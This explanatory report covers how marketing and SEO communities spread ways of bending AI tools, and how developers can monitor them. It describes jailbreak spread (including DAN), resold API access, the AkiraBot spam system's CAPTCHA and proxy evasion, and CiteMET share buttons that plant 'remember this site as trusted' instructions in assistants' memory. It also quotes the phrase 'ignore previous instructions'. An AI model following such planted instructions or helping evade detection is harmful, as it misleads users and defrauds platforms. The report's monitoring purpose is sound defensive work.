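# How paid marketing and SEO communities spread techniques for bending AI tools, and how developers can monitor them

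## Who joins these communities and what they pay for

Online marketers have shared methods for about as long as search engines have sent them customers. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of what they share has concerned AI. They discuss which prompts produce text that sells, how to connect AI models to other software, how to get a brand into a chatbot's answers, and sometimes how to make an AI tool do something its provider forbids. They do this in practitioner communities, which are forums, chat groups and memberships where people share methods they use to earn money. A paid community is a practitioner community that charges for entry. AI developers have a reason to monitor both free and paid communities, because members may share a way of misusing a model that the developer's staff have not yet seen.

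Most members appear to do ordinary, lawful marketing. They want customers, and they use AI to draft copy, find leads and handle routine mail. Nate Herkelman, who owns one of these groups, has a page on Microsoft's training site, *Learn With Nate Herkelman*, where he recommends a free AI automation group and its paid sister group. Outsiders have no count of who does what behind a paywall, so this judgement rests on what the groups advertise and to whom.

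### Three kinds of place

Paid communities usually run on a hosting service such as Skool or Circle, which provides the discussion board, video lessons and billing. Outsiders can read little beyond the sales page, so direct evidence from inside is limited.

Open trade channels include blogs, LinkedIn posts, YouTube videos, public SEO forums and free groups. One of the free groups, AI SEO Operators, has 3,300 members according to Skool, and its owner offers them free workflows and templates. One new member said they were a complete beginner and asked whether this was the right place.

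Cybercrime forums are rougher than marketing and SEO communities but cover some of the same topics. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on forums about SEO fraud and passive income (money earned with little ongoing work), as well as stolen accounts and cheating in video games.

The three kinds of community overlap. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes people who make strange AI images for Facebook payouts and learned how partly from YouTube influencers and partly from guides sold on Telegram, a messaging app. It still matters which kind of community a finding comes from, because talk of jailbreaks on a cybercrime forum is poor evidence about what a shopkeeper learns in a $99 membership.

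### Ordinary marketing and bending an AI tool

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means making pages rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which some sellers call AEO, means getting AI assistants to mention or cite a brand. Practitioners call a method black hat when it breaks a platform's rules, so what counts as black hat changes when the rules do. A workflow is a chain of automated steps that connects AI models to other software. Many members build their workflows in n8n, a program for connecting applications, and save them as templates that other people can load and run.

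A guardrail is any measure that makes a model refuse, filter or limit a request, and a jailbreak is wording or a set-up meant to make the model ignore its guardrails. Bending an AI tool here means getting it to do what its provider or a platform forbids, or to favour someone without the user knowing. Jailbreaking is one way to do this, but bending also includes cases where the model has nothing to refuse. For instance, a web button that offers to summarise a page with an AI assistant can also carry an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source.

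An owner is doing something permitted when they use a workflow to research sales leads and draft messages, then read the drafts before sending them. Breton sells training in roughly this kind of work in *Authority Hacker AI Accelerator* and tells buyers that they will review the output themselves.

A borderline case is the person who copies a directory of local doctors and has a model turn each entry into sentences, producing hundreds of near-empty pages to carry adverts. The model's provider may not object, but the search engine may well treat the pages as spam, depending largely on whether they add any information that the directory lacked.

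Users banned by a chatbot provider are forbidden to buy a resold account, and jailbreaking a model to get material it would otherwise refuse is also forbidden. Hughes and colleagues found both practices on cybercrime forums, along with the doubtful one.

### What a membership contains

Sellers bundle courses, templates and live calls with a discussion board where members help one another. Skool's public catalogue, *Discover Communities or Create Your Own*, listed the first two groups in the table in November 2026. The third is Breton's group on Circle, and the fourth comes from *13 Hours Left*, a sales post by The AI Profit Boardroom. All the figures and descriptions are sellers' claims.

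| Group | Price a month | Members claimed | Ready-made material advertised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SEO: Rank Expand Academy | $99 | 1,100 | Templates for microsites (very small websites), AI workflows | Skool |
| Maker School: AI Automation | $184 | 2,800 | AI templates | Skool |
| Authority Hacker AI Accelerator | Not shown | 1,500 | n8n workflows for inboxes, cold outreach, lead research and content | Breton |
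| AI Profit Boardroom | $59 | Not shown | More than 100 AI workflows | The AI Profit Boardroom |

The first two sellers also promise members a first client within 90 days or their money back. That promise is typical, and it reflects what members pay for. They learn techniques, but much of the product is help with finding clients, setting prices and keeping at the work.

*What do you get if you upgrade to AIS+?* lists six courses in the paid group that Herkelman runs under the shorter name Nate Herk: one for orientation, one on building a portfolio, one on Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), and three on winning clients and growing an agency. Members also get a weekly call with Herk and technical support when something breaks. The older n8n lessons are now in an archive because, Herk writes, the way people build has moved on, so members are paying partly for lessons that are kept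 up to date.

Herk says the group is for people with a career who fear falling behind, and for small business owners who would rather automate than hire. Herk tells anyone struggling to pay bills not to join, and warns that people who expect to get rich quickly will be frustrated. Other sellers are less restrained. The owner of AI Automation Academy X put "$20k+/month" at the top of a listing that showed one member and offered more than 50 templates for $49 a month.

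### Why teaching a method can pay better than using it

Skool Finder, a third-party directory, lists a group called GenHQ, which teaches people to make adverts and other creative work with AI, at 1,554 members and $97 a month. If every member paid that price, the owner would take

1,554 × $97 = $150,738 a month,

or about $150,700. This is a ceiling. GenHQ also sells a year for $970, and if everyone chose the annual price the monthly average would drop to about $125,600. Some members may have joined at an older, lower price or pay nothing at all. The host takes a share as well: 2.9% on its $99 plan, according to *Skool Plans*, a page on a software comparison site, which would come to some $4,400 at the ceiling. Staff and advertising cost more again.

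Even a fraction of the ceiling compares well with what many methods earn. The small AI money-making schemes that Hughes and colleagues saw on cybercrime forums often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Someone could match that income by teaching such a scheme to about fifteen people at $97 a month, and would no longer need the scheme to keep working.

Teaching a technique does not always earn more than using it. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, profiled a seller of AI-made e-books with revenue of $1.2 million a year, a "substantial part" of it from a $99-a-month course. At its peak of 304 members, the course could have brought in about $360,000 a year, less than a third of the total. Membership then fell by about a tenth, to 273, during the few weeks of reporting. An owner losing members at that rate has to keep recruiting, and offering new "secrets" is one way to do it.

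### What members share and what they keep back

Members who share a useful method get several things in return, including points awarded by the hosting software. According to Skool's *How do points and levels work?*, each like on a post earns its author one point. Members need 5 points to reach level 2, 20 for level 3, and 33,015 for the top level. Community owners can restrict courses to members who have reached a certain level. Herk's course on the business model behind Herk's own agency opens at level 3, so a newcomer needs twenty likes to see it. Because points come from likes, they reward posts that other members enjoy reading, whether or not the methods work.

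Sharing also brings business. Herk advertises job postings, referrals and joint projects in the members' feed every week, and members who have shown some competence in public are more likely to get this work. Others post because they want help with a broken workflow.

However, many methods stop working once everyone uses them. ClickZ's *Keeping an Eye on Black Hat SEO* is an undated column from the years when Google still had a +1 button, so its tactics are out of date, but it documents this process well. The columnist read more than 4,000 threads on a public black hat forum, about a month of posts. One poster revealed a way of getting links from blogs on Tumblr. TechCrunch, a technology news site, wrote about the trick soon afterwards, and by the time the columnist tried it, the loophole had been closed. The columnist felt certain that forum users were keeping better techniques to themselves,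 which is plausible, but reading the forum could not have confirmed it.

A method can also stop making money without a platform acting against it. If a thousand members publish the same kind of e-book in the same month, they compete for the same buyers.

A trick sold to 1,100 people gives each buyer little advantage, which is a problem for the owner of a large paid community. Coaching and lessons on finding clients stay useful even when many people have them, which probably explains why they fill so much of the course list. Herk saves the details of real deals (how a member found the client, what the member charged) for live events, and describes them as "the stuff people normally guard". Hughes and colleagues report that sellers on cybercrime forums give methods away once those methods have lost enough of their effect. A method in a free post may therefore be nearly obsolete, or it may be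 there to lure readers in.

### From the free teaser to the paid tier

The free material used to attract paying members is often substantial. Herk's free group has more than 305,600 members and over 100 ready-to-import templates, according to the *AI Automation Society Community Review* by Community Hunter, a site that earns commission from some of the groups it covers. Herk claims more than 3,500 members for the paid tier. If both figures are roughly right, there is a little over one paying member for every hundred members of the free group. In this case, a great deal of working material is available for free, and members pay for a structured way to study it and someone to answer their questions.

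Other teasers contain very little. Covucci's *Forbidden ChatGPT prompts flood Threads* describes a wave of posts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that promised prompts too dangerous for general use. The prompts were plain business requests. One asked ChatGPT to play an SEO expert and plan a blog earning $5,000 a month. One of the accounts was selling a prompt pack for $47. The word "forbidden" was advertising copy, so anyone who searches for it to collect such posts will find many from people trying to sell ordinary products such as T-shirts.

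The AI Profit Boardroom's owner gives readers of the sales post 13 hours to claim, for $59, bonuses supposedly worth more than $53,000. Those who pay $399 for a year also get a licence to rebrand the group's systems and sell them as their own service, and the bundle includes training in how to run a paid Skool community. Some buyers will presumably become sellers, so the same workflow can turn up under several brand names. Three listings that offer it do not amount to three independent discoveries.

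### Cases against sellers of AI income schemes

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has pursued several businesses that sold AI as a route to easy income. The FTC's complaint of 1 July 2026 in *In the Matter of Publishing.com, LLC* describes most fully how such a business ran. The company had sold a course in audiobook publishing since 2019 and renamed it AI Publishing Academy in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared.

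Adverts on Facebook and YouTube offered a free training video in exchange for an email address. In the video, the founders claimed to have a foolproof system and said only course buyers would get the details. The course usually cost $1,995. Coaches then encouraged buyers to add a second programme, usually priced at $9,800, which included software that drafts books. At the $1,000 to $3,000 a month advertised in the promotional emails, someone who bought both would have needed between four months and a year to recover the fees alone.

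Many buyers made no profit, according to the complaint. One reported spending more than $49,000 on advertising. Another told the FTC that the founders "make most of their money selling the AI publishing dream to you". The company advertised a no-questions-asked refund guarantee, but for a time buyers had to publish a book of at least 25,000 words to qualify. The FTC also alleged that the company gave free coaching in exchange for five-star reviews and showed testimonials from its own employees without disclosing that they worked there. The FTC announced that the final order requires the company and its two founders to pay $1.5 million and to have evidence for any future claims about earnings.

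Other offers involved larger sums. Air AI sold licences and promised business growth, and the FTC (2025) alleged that customers lost as much as $250,000. The later settlement bans its operators from selling business opportunities and sets a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC expects to collect only $50,000 because the defendants could not pay the rest. Ascend Ecom charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open online shops run with supposedly cutting-edge AI tools and, according to the FTC, took at least $25 million. The FTC's August 2023 case against Automators AI and related companies ended with a lifetime ban covering both online shops and coaching programmes for them.

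These cases are good evidence that some paid methods do not earn what the seller promises, but they do not show how often this happens. The defendants settled, so most of the details remain allegations, and regulators pick the sellers who have drawn the most complaints. The charges concern promises about income and refunds, not whether a given jailbreak or GEO trick works on a model.

The proof of success that sellers display is easy to fake, which is a reason to discount it. 404 Media's *How I Bought a Private Jet by Selling 10 Subscriptions* includes a staged video in which the reporter sits alone in a photo studio while payment notices stream onto a phone and a laptop shows takings of $51,000 for the day.

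## Sorting the techniques that members share

An analyst who follows these communities will see far more posts than anyone can test, so they need to be sorted first. Sorting them by the obstacle each technique gets round is more useful than sorting by topic, because one post titled "AI content at scale" may describe honest product copy while another with the same title describes a way past a spam filter. The analyst can identify the obstacle by asking what would have stopped the author from simply asking an AI tool for the material and using it openly. The answer largely determines who is harmed and who holds the evidence.

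| Class | What the method gets round | Who suffers | Does a single request break the AI provider's rules? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass content | Nothing | Readers and competing sites, if the content is poor or false | Usually not | The AI provider sees the volume, and search engines see the result |
| 2. Refusals | A model's guardrails | Depends on what the model then produces | Yes | The AI provider |
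| 3. Account limits | Bans, regional limits, usage caps and prices | The provider, people whose cards or credits pay for the use, sometimes the buyer | Yes, whatever it asks for, because the access is unauthorised | The AI provider, and any cloud company or reseller in between |
| 4. Outside detection | Another platform's checks for spam, bots or AI text | That platform and its users | Seldom in any way a reviewer could recognise | Mainly the other platform |
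| 5. Planted text | The judgement of someone else's AI assistant | The assistant's user, and honest competitors | Often there is no request to judge | The assistant's provider, and anyone who inspects the page |

The class records the obstacle, and the analyst has to check separately whether the method works. If a post describes several methods, the analyst classifies each one and files the post under the class of the method it mainly sells or explains.

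### What belongs in each class

Mass content covers methods that meet no obstacle, such as a template for 500 product descriptions. A template for 500 reviews by customers who do not exist also belongs here if the model writes them without objecting. The descriptions are ordinary marketing, but the reviews break Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which names fake reviews as an example of deceptive activity, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which ban deceit. An analyst therefore needs to note each method's purpose as well as its class. Both companies also ban spam, but neither policy gives a number of pages or messages at which marketing becomes spam.

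Techniques for getting around refusals work because a model has little to judge a request by except its wording. People misstate their purpose, present the request as fiction, or split it into parts that look harmless separately. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and OpenAI forbids both circumventing its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so a member who tries these techniques only out of curiosity still breaks the rules. The provider is best placed to spot these attempts because it has both the refused request and the reworded one.

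Account limits include bans, regional restrictions, usage caps and price. The evidence on how people get round them comes from cybercrime forums and open trade channels, and it does not show how common the practice is in paid marketing groups. Okta, a company that sells login software, found more than half a dozen services reselling access to AI models on underground forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of the official price. Its advertising said it kept prices low by pooling accounts that had received free credit from cloud companies and routing each buyer's request through one of them. The operators had left a status page public, and it listed 881 users.

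Buyers take a risk in return for the discount, because every prompt passes through the reseller, who can read it, sell it, or have a cheaper model answer it. An agency that runs client mail through such a service also exposes its clients. Other people may also be paying for the access. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, companies' unprotected support chatbots and stolen credit cards among the resellers' sources. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers working openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

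The content of a request hardly matters in this class. Even a request for a birthday poem is part of a breach if it reaches Anthropic through an unauthorised reseller. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's approval since 20 November. The rule does not apply to an application merely because it uses the models to power its features, so a member who sells a lead-research tool built on them does not need approval on that ground.

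Posts about getting back in after a ban need to be sorted carefully. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and its January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how much of the rise came from resale. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. Some people who complain about a ban in a forum will have a fair case, and a post that explains how to appeal does not belong in this class.

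Techniques for evading outside detection change either the text or an account's behaviour. Rewriting makes each message different, and pacing spreads posts out so that an automated account looks like a person's. Hughes and colleagues point out that varied, human-like text weakens defences that rely on recognising repeated patterns. Anthropic forbids its users to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms. OpenAI's policies have no clause that broad, but they ban spam, scams and impersonation.

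Neither company can easily enforce these rules by looking at the request alone. A request to make a paragraph sound less stiff looks the same whether it comes from a spammer or from someone writing in a second language. The AI provider may never see the pacing, because a scheduler elsewhere in the workflow can handle it.

Some of the bypasses that members advertise probably don't bypass anything, because many websites have little defence against bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test of 21,491 sites in which 65.3% let all ten test bots through. DataDome sells bot protection and so benefits from a high figure, but even a much lower one would make a member's report that their bot got through weak evidence of a new technique.

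Planted text targets an assistant that someone else is using. One form is prompt injection, where the author puts instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Another is a group of websites that pose as independent and all recommend the same product. Anthropic forbids using its models to seed AI systems' sources with content that misrepresents where it came from. This rule does not prohibit honest GEO. But the person planting the text may have written it without AI, in which case no AI provider has an account to suspend.

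### Harmful requests and harmful patterns

A harmful request breaks the rules in a way that a reviewer could recognise from the request and its answer alone. A harmful pattern is a set of requests that would each pass review separately but together do damage through their number or shared purpose. Jailbreaks usually involve harmful requests. Mass-producing content and evading outside detection mostly create harmful patterns, so a developer who looks only for harmful requests will miss much of what marketers do.

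Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to cheat advertisers. For this reason, some rules describe patterns of behavior directly. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* has a "scaled abuse" list that includes click farming, manipulating traffic figures, and managing multiple accounts to evade detection.

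A filter that checks one request at a time cannot solve this problem by becoming more accurate. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags one honest marketing request in every 1,000 (an invented rate). A spammer sends 420,000 requests for friendly sales messages, and they read just like the honest ones. The filter would flag

420,000 × 1/1,000 = 420 requests.

An honest agency that sent the same number would also get about 420 flags, so the provider couldn't tell from the flag counts which customer was the spammer.

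Looking across many requests gives better clues. The provider might notice one account sending the same instructions thousands of times with only a business name changed. Tools that group large numbers of conversations, such as Anthropic's Clio, can help staff find this repetition. But a retailer that has a model describe every item in its catalogue produces much the same pattern. The two cases differ in where the text goes afterwards, which the AI provider usually cannot see. A forum post that explains what a workflow is for can supply that information, which is one of the better reasons to monitor these communities.

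Operators can also divide their work among several companies' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and does not always stay with one AI model. Each provider may then see only a small, unremarkable part of the pattern. Developers' published case reports are little help in judging how common such patterns are. Anthropic chose the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because they were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical.

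### AkiraBot, a spam system built on ordinary requests

AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write spam for an SEO service. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *AkiraBot*, an analysis of the program's files by the security company SentinelOne. Those files do not show whether the operators belonged to a practitioner community, so the case provides evidence about a technique but little about how it spread.

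The program worked through lists of websites, mostly those of small and medium-sized businesses, and collected some text from each. It then gave GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a standard sales message and asked for a version adapted to that business. The instructions described the model as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. Another part of the program submitted the result through the site's contact form or live chat window.

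Many of these sites used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. AkiraBot imitated an ordinary visitor's browser and used commercial puzzle-solving services when that failed. It also sent its traffic through a commercial proxy network so that the messages seemed to come from many places. A control panel let the operator work on many sites at once, and log files recorded which submissions succeeded.

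The messages promised to get the recipient's site onto the front page of search results for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the offer a scam. The sellers used dozens of web addresses, most of them variations on the names Akira and ServiceWrap. Both names had many five-star reviews on the review site Trustpilot, often from people who had posted only one other review, a few days earlier. SentinelOne suspects that the operators generated some of these reviews but could not be certain. It also found a 2023 spam comment advertising the same service, so the business is probably older than its AI-written messages.

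Readers can easily misread the two best-known figures about AkiraBot. The logs from all the files together list more than 420,000 targeted websites. The figure of 80,000 successful submissions comes only from the files of January 2025, which also list about 11,000 failures. Dividing 80,000 by 420,000 gives 19%, but that is not the success rate, because the two numbers come from different sets of files. The January files alone give

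80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 11,000) = 88%.

Most of the defences AkiraBot met in that period evidently failed. SentinelOne gives no sales figures, but even if only one in 1,000 of those 80,000 site owners had subscribed at $30 a month, the operators would have taken $2,400 a month.

AkiraBot belongs mainly under outside detection. Its imitation browser, puzzle-solving and intermediary computers were all used to get past websites' defences. The rewriting probably was too, since a filter cannot block a message by its wording when every copy is different. The bulk drafting also counts as mass content. The files contain no sign of a jailbreak, and the model had no evident reason to refuse a request for a marketing message. There is no sign of resold access either, and Futurism thought the operators were almost certainly paying OpenAI. The messages were meant for business owners to read, so they are not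 planted text.

The main victims were the business owners, who had to deal with the spam and might pay for a worthless service. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026) also lists sites hosted by Shopify, Wix, Squarespace and GoDaddy among those harmed. Each owner saw only one message, which appeared to be about their own business. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the 80,000 successes came within four months, or roughly 660 a day. OpenAI could see the requests together, but the volume may not have stood out, since a busy online shop could easily send that many.

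The folders holding the different versions of the program had unrelated names, but SentinelOne connected them because every version contained the same login for the network of intermediary computers and one of two OpenAI keys (codes OpenAI uses to identify which account to charge). SentinelOne does not explain how it obtained the files. It shared its findings with OpenAI, which replied that using its output for spam was against its policies, that it had disabled "the API key involved", and that it would disable any associated assets it found. OpenAI mentioned one key, although SentinelOne had found two, and did not say whether it had noticed the activity itself. The earliest files date from September 2024, about seven months before SentinelOne published its analysis on 9 April 2025.

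Website owners could no longer block the messages by their wording. SentinelOne recommended blocking the web addresses that the messages advertised, because the operators had to include one to sell anything.

### Three invented posts

The first post could appear in a paid community or a free one:

> I made 600 suburb pages for my plumbing client from one spreadsheet. The scheduler spaces them out so Google thinks a person is posting. The template is in the comments.

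This post goes under outside detection, with mass content as a second class. The author added a scheduler to pace the work specifically so that a search engine would believe a person was doing it. Without the scheduler, the post would be mass content alone, because producing 600 pages doesn't bypass anything. No single request to the model is likely to look wrong, since each asks for a page about plumbing in a named suburb. The search engine can best see the result, while the AI provider could at most notice 600 similar requests. The analyst should save the template's description, because other members may load the same workflow and produce the same pattern.

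The second post is about access:

> I got banned again last week. Now I pay a guy on Telegram a fifth of list price for the same model, with no ID check, and my old workflow runs fine.

This is an account-limits post, even if the workflow only sorts invoices. The author has been banned at least twice and is using someone else's access to return, which Anthropic's policy forbids. The low price suggests that the reseller is using free credits or stolen cards, or selling a cheaper model under a false name, but the post does not show which. The provider whose model is being sold can look for the reseller's accounts. If the reseller depends on cloud credits, the cloud company holds the sign-up records, which is why Okta notified Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic about the services it had found.

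The third post is ambiguous:

> The chatbot kept refusing my supplement emails. I reworded the brief and now it writes all 40. Happy to share.

The author may have bypassed a refusal or may have stopped asking for something objectionable. If the first brief claimed that the supplement cures arthritis and the second only describes the ingredients, the model answered a different, acceptable request, and the post is mass content. If the author kept the false claim and disguised its purpose, the post describes a jailbreak. The refusal is not enough to classify the post, because under Anthropic's policy, meeting a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

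*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' refusals, had its labellers mark a request as ambiguous whenever it could reasonably be read as either benign or malicious. The analyst should do the same here, recording both possible classes and the fact that would decide between them, which is what changed in the brief. Later replies may reveal it. Until then, the analyst should leave the post out of any count of jailbreaks, because a team that counts every complaint about a refusal will report many jailbreaks that never happened.

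## Tracing how a technique spreads

After classifying a post, an analyst will usually want to know where the method came from and how far it has spread. A trick that one person posted this week is less urgent than one that someone other than its original poster has already turned into a plugin. Tracing can also show whether forty posts about one template are separate discoveries or come from one seller's customers.

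### Choosing a signature

A signature is a feature that lets an analyst recognise a technique wherever it appears, whatever the poster calls it. It can be an unusual phrase or a default setting in a template. SentinelOne in effect used one when it connected the versions of AkiraBot through the proxy login they all contained.

Product names are a poor way to trace a technique, because resellers rename what they sell. The wording inside a template tends to last longer, since people who copy one often change only the brand or the topic.

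Finding a technique by its wording can take a great deal of checking. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for web pages containing instructions aimed at AI systems. They gathered known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and substituted synonyms until they had 3,963 of them. They then searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive of the web, and added results from two services that scan for machines connected to the internet. The phrases matched 31,206 times. After checking the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, the researchers accepted 15,387 as real instructions to an AI system:

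15,387 ÷ 31,206 = 49%.

Many matches were false because tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. An analyst who follows marketers will have this problem too, and it will get worse once the trade press covers a method, because many later posts that mention it will be commentary.

### Grouping variants

People alter what they copy, so analysts need a rule for deciding when two texts are versions of one technique. One option is to count the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Khodayari and colleagues instead replaced details such as numbers with placeholders, then measured how much the words in two texts overlapped. They assigned texts to the same template when the overlap exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their 15,387 instructions fell into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions.

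Choosing the cut-off takes judgement. A cut-off that is too strict makes every new brand name look like a new technique, while one that is too loose merges unrelated sales pitches. Before trusting the groups, it helps to read a few pairs that fall just on either side of the cut-off.

Counting copies can also mislead, because one site may hold hundreds of them. One template in the same study, which told AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to cite it, appeared on 540 pages of a single site. Another, which told them to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 sites. Even a thousand sites may belong to one owner, or a hosting company may have added the text to all of them, so the analyst should try to count the people who separately chose to use a technique.

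### First-seen dates and lags

A first-seen date is the earliest date on which the analyst finds a technique in a given place. The lag between two places is the difference:

lag = first-seen date in the second place − first-seen date in the first.

A first-seen date is only the latest date by which a technique can have arrived, so lags calculated from these dates are often wrong. Suppose a technique reaches a forum on 10 January and a public website on 20 February, a true lag of 41 days. An analyst who joins the forum on 1 February and can't read older posts will measure 19 days. Another who joins on 1 March will conclude that the technique spread from the website to the forum. These mistakes are most likely with paid communities, which have no public archive and which an analyst may join long after the useful posts appeared.

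Archived copies of web pages can show that a technique was in use before researchers found it. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on pages in October 2025, then looked up earlier versions of those pages. For 8,620 pages, the Internet Archive held a copy from about a year before, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an instruction. Dating the instructions to October 2025 would therefore have been about a year or more too late for most of these pages. Because the researchers started from pages that still had the text, they could not count the site owners who had tried the technique and dropped it.

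Each date in a trace needs a note of the evidence for it. The date on a blog post is weaker evidence than an archived copy, because the author can revise the post without changing the date.

### Packaging

Packaging means turning a method into something others can use without understanding it, such as a plugin, a web form that generates the necessary text, or a template for sale. It deserves its own date because it greatly increases the number of possible users. A shop owner who previously had to read a post and follow it now only has to install something.

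Packaging a technique as a tool also tends to make it easier to recognise, since everyone who installs the tool starts from the same default wording. The date of packaging is often the easiest one in a trace to confirm, because code-hosting sites normally keep a dated history of every change.

### How jailbreak prompts travelled in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the main historical baseline, following jailbreaks through ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (group chat spaces), three prompt-sharing websites, and two public datasets. They found the Discord servers by searching a directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results for channels where members collected prompts.

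The researchers identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on tags applied by each platform's users. To check this, three people labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The prompts came from places for ChatGPT enthusiasts and jailbreakers. None of these was a paid marketing community, so analysts can use the results for comparison but not as evidence about marketers.

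Shen and colleagues measured the similarity between jailbreak prompts by counting character edits, linked any two prompts whose similarity was above 0.5, and ran an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. It found 131 clusters, which they call "communities", although each is a group of similar prompts, not people. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters reached two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

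The prompts that spread usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites last, an average of 23 days after their first appearance. The oldest large cluster grew from a prompt known as DAN, for "do anything now", which had ChatGPT play a character without rules. It appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord 32 days later, on 9 February.

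A monitoring team should be careful about planning around the 23-day average. A few very slow cases can raise an average considerably. If nine techniques took 13 days and a tenth took 113, the average would be 23. The figure also covers only prompts that reached a website, so it excludes jailbreaks that stayed on Discord throughout the year, which may be the ones a developer would most like to know about.

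One cluster of prompts meant to draw out unethical answers spread slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users asked others not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection. The request seems to have worked for more than three months, even though the researchers had found these servers through a public directory. Members of a paid community have another reason to keep quiet, since anyone they tell may become a competitor. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later study, attributes 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord.

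The usual path was changing before the year ended. From September 2023, websites supplied about three-quarters of the jailbreak prompts, and two of the eleven large clusters appeared only on the site FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues attribute the change to users combining a jailbreak with a model and publishing the pair as a ready-made service, which they then promoted on Reddit and Discord. A team that relied on the old path and monitored only Reddit and Discord would have started missing jailbreak prompts within months.

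Developers can also trace jailbreaks through the accounts that share them. Of 803 such accounts, 632 shared only one prompt, but 28 shared prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Developers may therefore find new methods sooner by following a few persistent accounts than by searching for the wording of old methods.

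### The CiteMET share buttons

By contrast, the inventor of the AI share buttons known as CiteMET published the method on a blog under their own name and wanted people to copy it. Evidence of the buttons' early spread comes from open trade channels, and later evidence comes from Microsoft's records of links in email.

Most of the big AI assistants let a website link to a new chat with the user's request already filled in. This has innocent uses, such as a button that offers to summarise a long article. CiteMET, a form of planted text, adds an instruction to the summary request telling the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source. Some assistants have a memory, a store of facts and preferences that they draw on in later conversations. If the assistant saves the instruction there, it may favour the site weeks after the visitor has forgotten the button.

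Yesilyurt, the marketer who devised the technique, had been losing visitors from Google. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) compares the technique to building an email list. The technique's name stands for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". The post was free to read and included examples for news outlets, online shops and recipe blogs, among others.

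| Event | Date | Days since the blog post | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesilyurt publishes the method | 29 June 2025 | 0 | The date on the post |
| Yesilyurt's follow-up links to another person's plugin | 2 July 2025 | 3 | The date on the follow-up |
| The company LLMrefs announces packaged code | 10 November 2025 | 134 | The company's list of posts |
| Microsoft publishes its findings | 10 February 2026 | 226 | The date of the report |

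The 29 June date is reliable only as the day the method became public. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt writes of having had the idea "today", but also describes trying the buttons on the 20 most-visited pages and then extending them to the whole site, which is a lot of work for one day. The trial may have begun before the post, or Yesilyurt may have added the account of it afterwards, since the page data record a later change on 2 November 2025.

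The same edit makes it unclear when the technique was packaged into tools. The post now links to a WordPress plugin by Yesilyurt and to a free web form, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, which generates the share-button links. Either link could have been there from the beginning or been added months later. The follow-up, *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), provides a better date because Yesilyurt lists someone else's plugin among the responses to the first post. An analyst would still want to check that plugin's code history to confirm the three days and to see whether its buttons included the instruction to remember or only asked for a summary.

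According to the follow-up, hundreds of people, by Yesilyurt's own count, commented or got in touch within those three days, and several marketers posted about the buttons on LinkedIn. Yesilyurt adds that none of the help given to these teams was paid consultancy. Nothing in the trace comes from a paid community. Owners of such communities may well have taught the buttons to their members, perhaps presenting them as their own discovery, but because anyone could read about the method for free, there is no sign of whether they did.

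The packaged code came from LLMrefs, a company that offers to track how often AI search mentions a brand. *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (Berry, 2025) credits the method to Yesilyurt and announces a free library, also called citemet, that produces the links for the major assistants. A web developer can install the library with one command. LLMrefs' *Open Source* page dates the announcement to 10 November. AInauten also packaged the idea in its undated *AI SUMMARY WIDGET*, which comes with a preset named "Cite & Remember".

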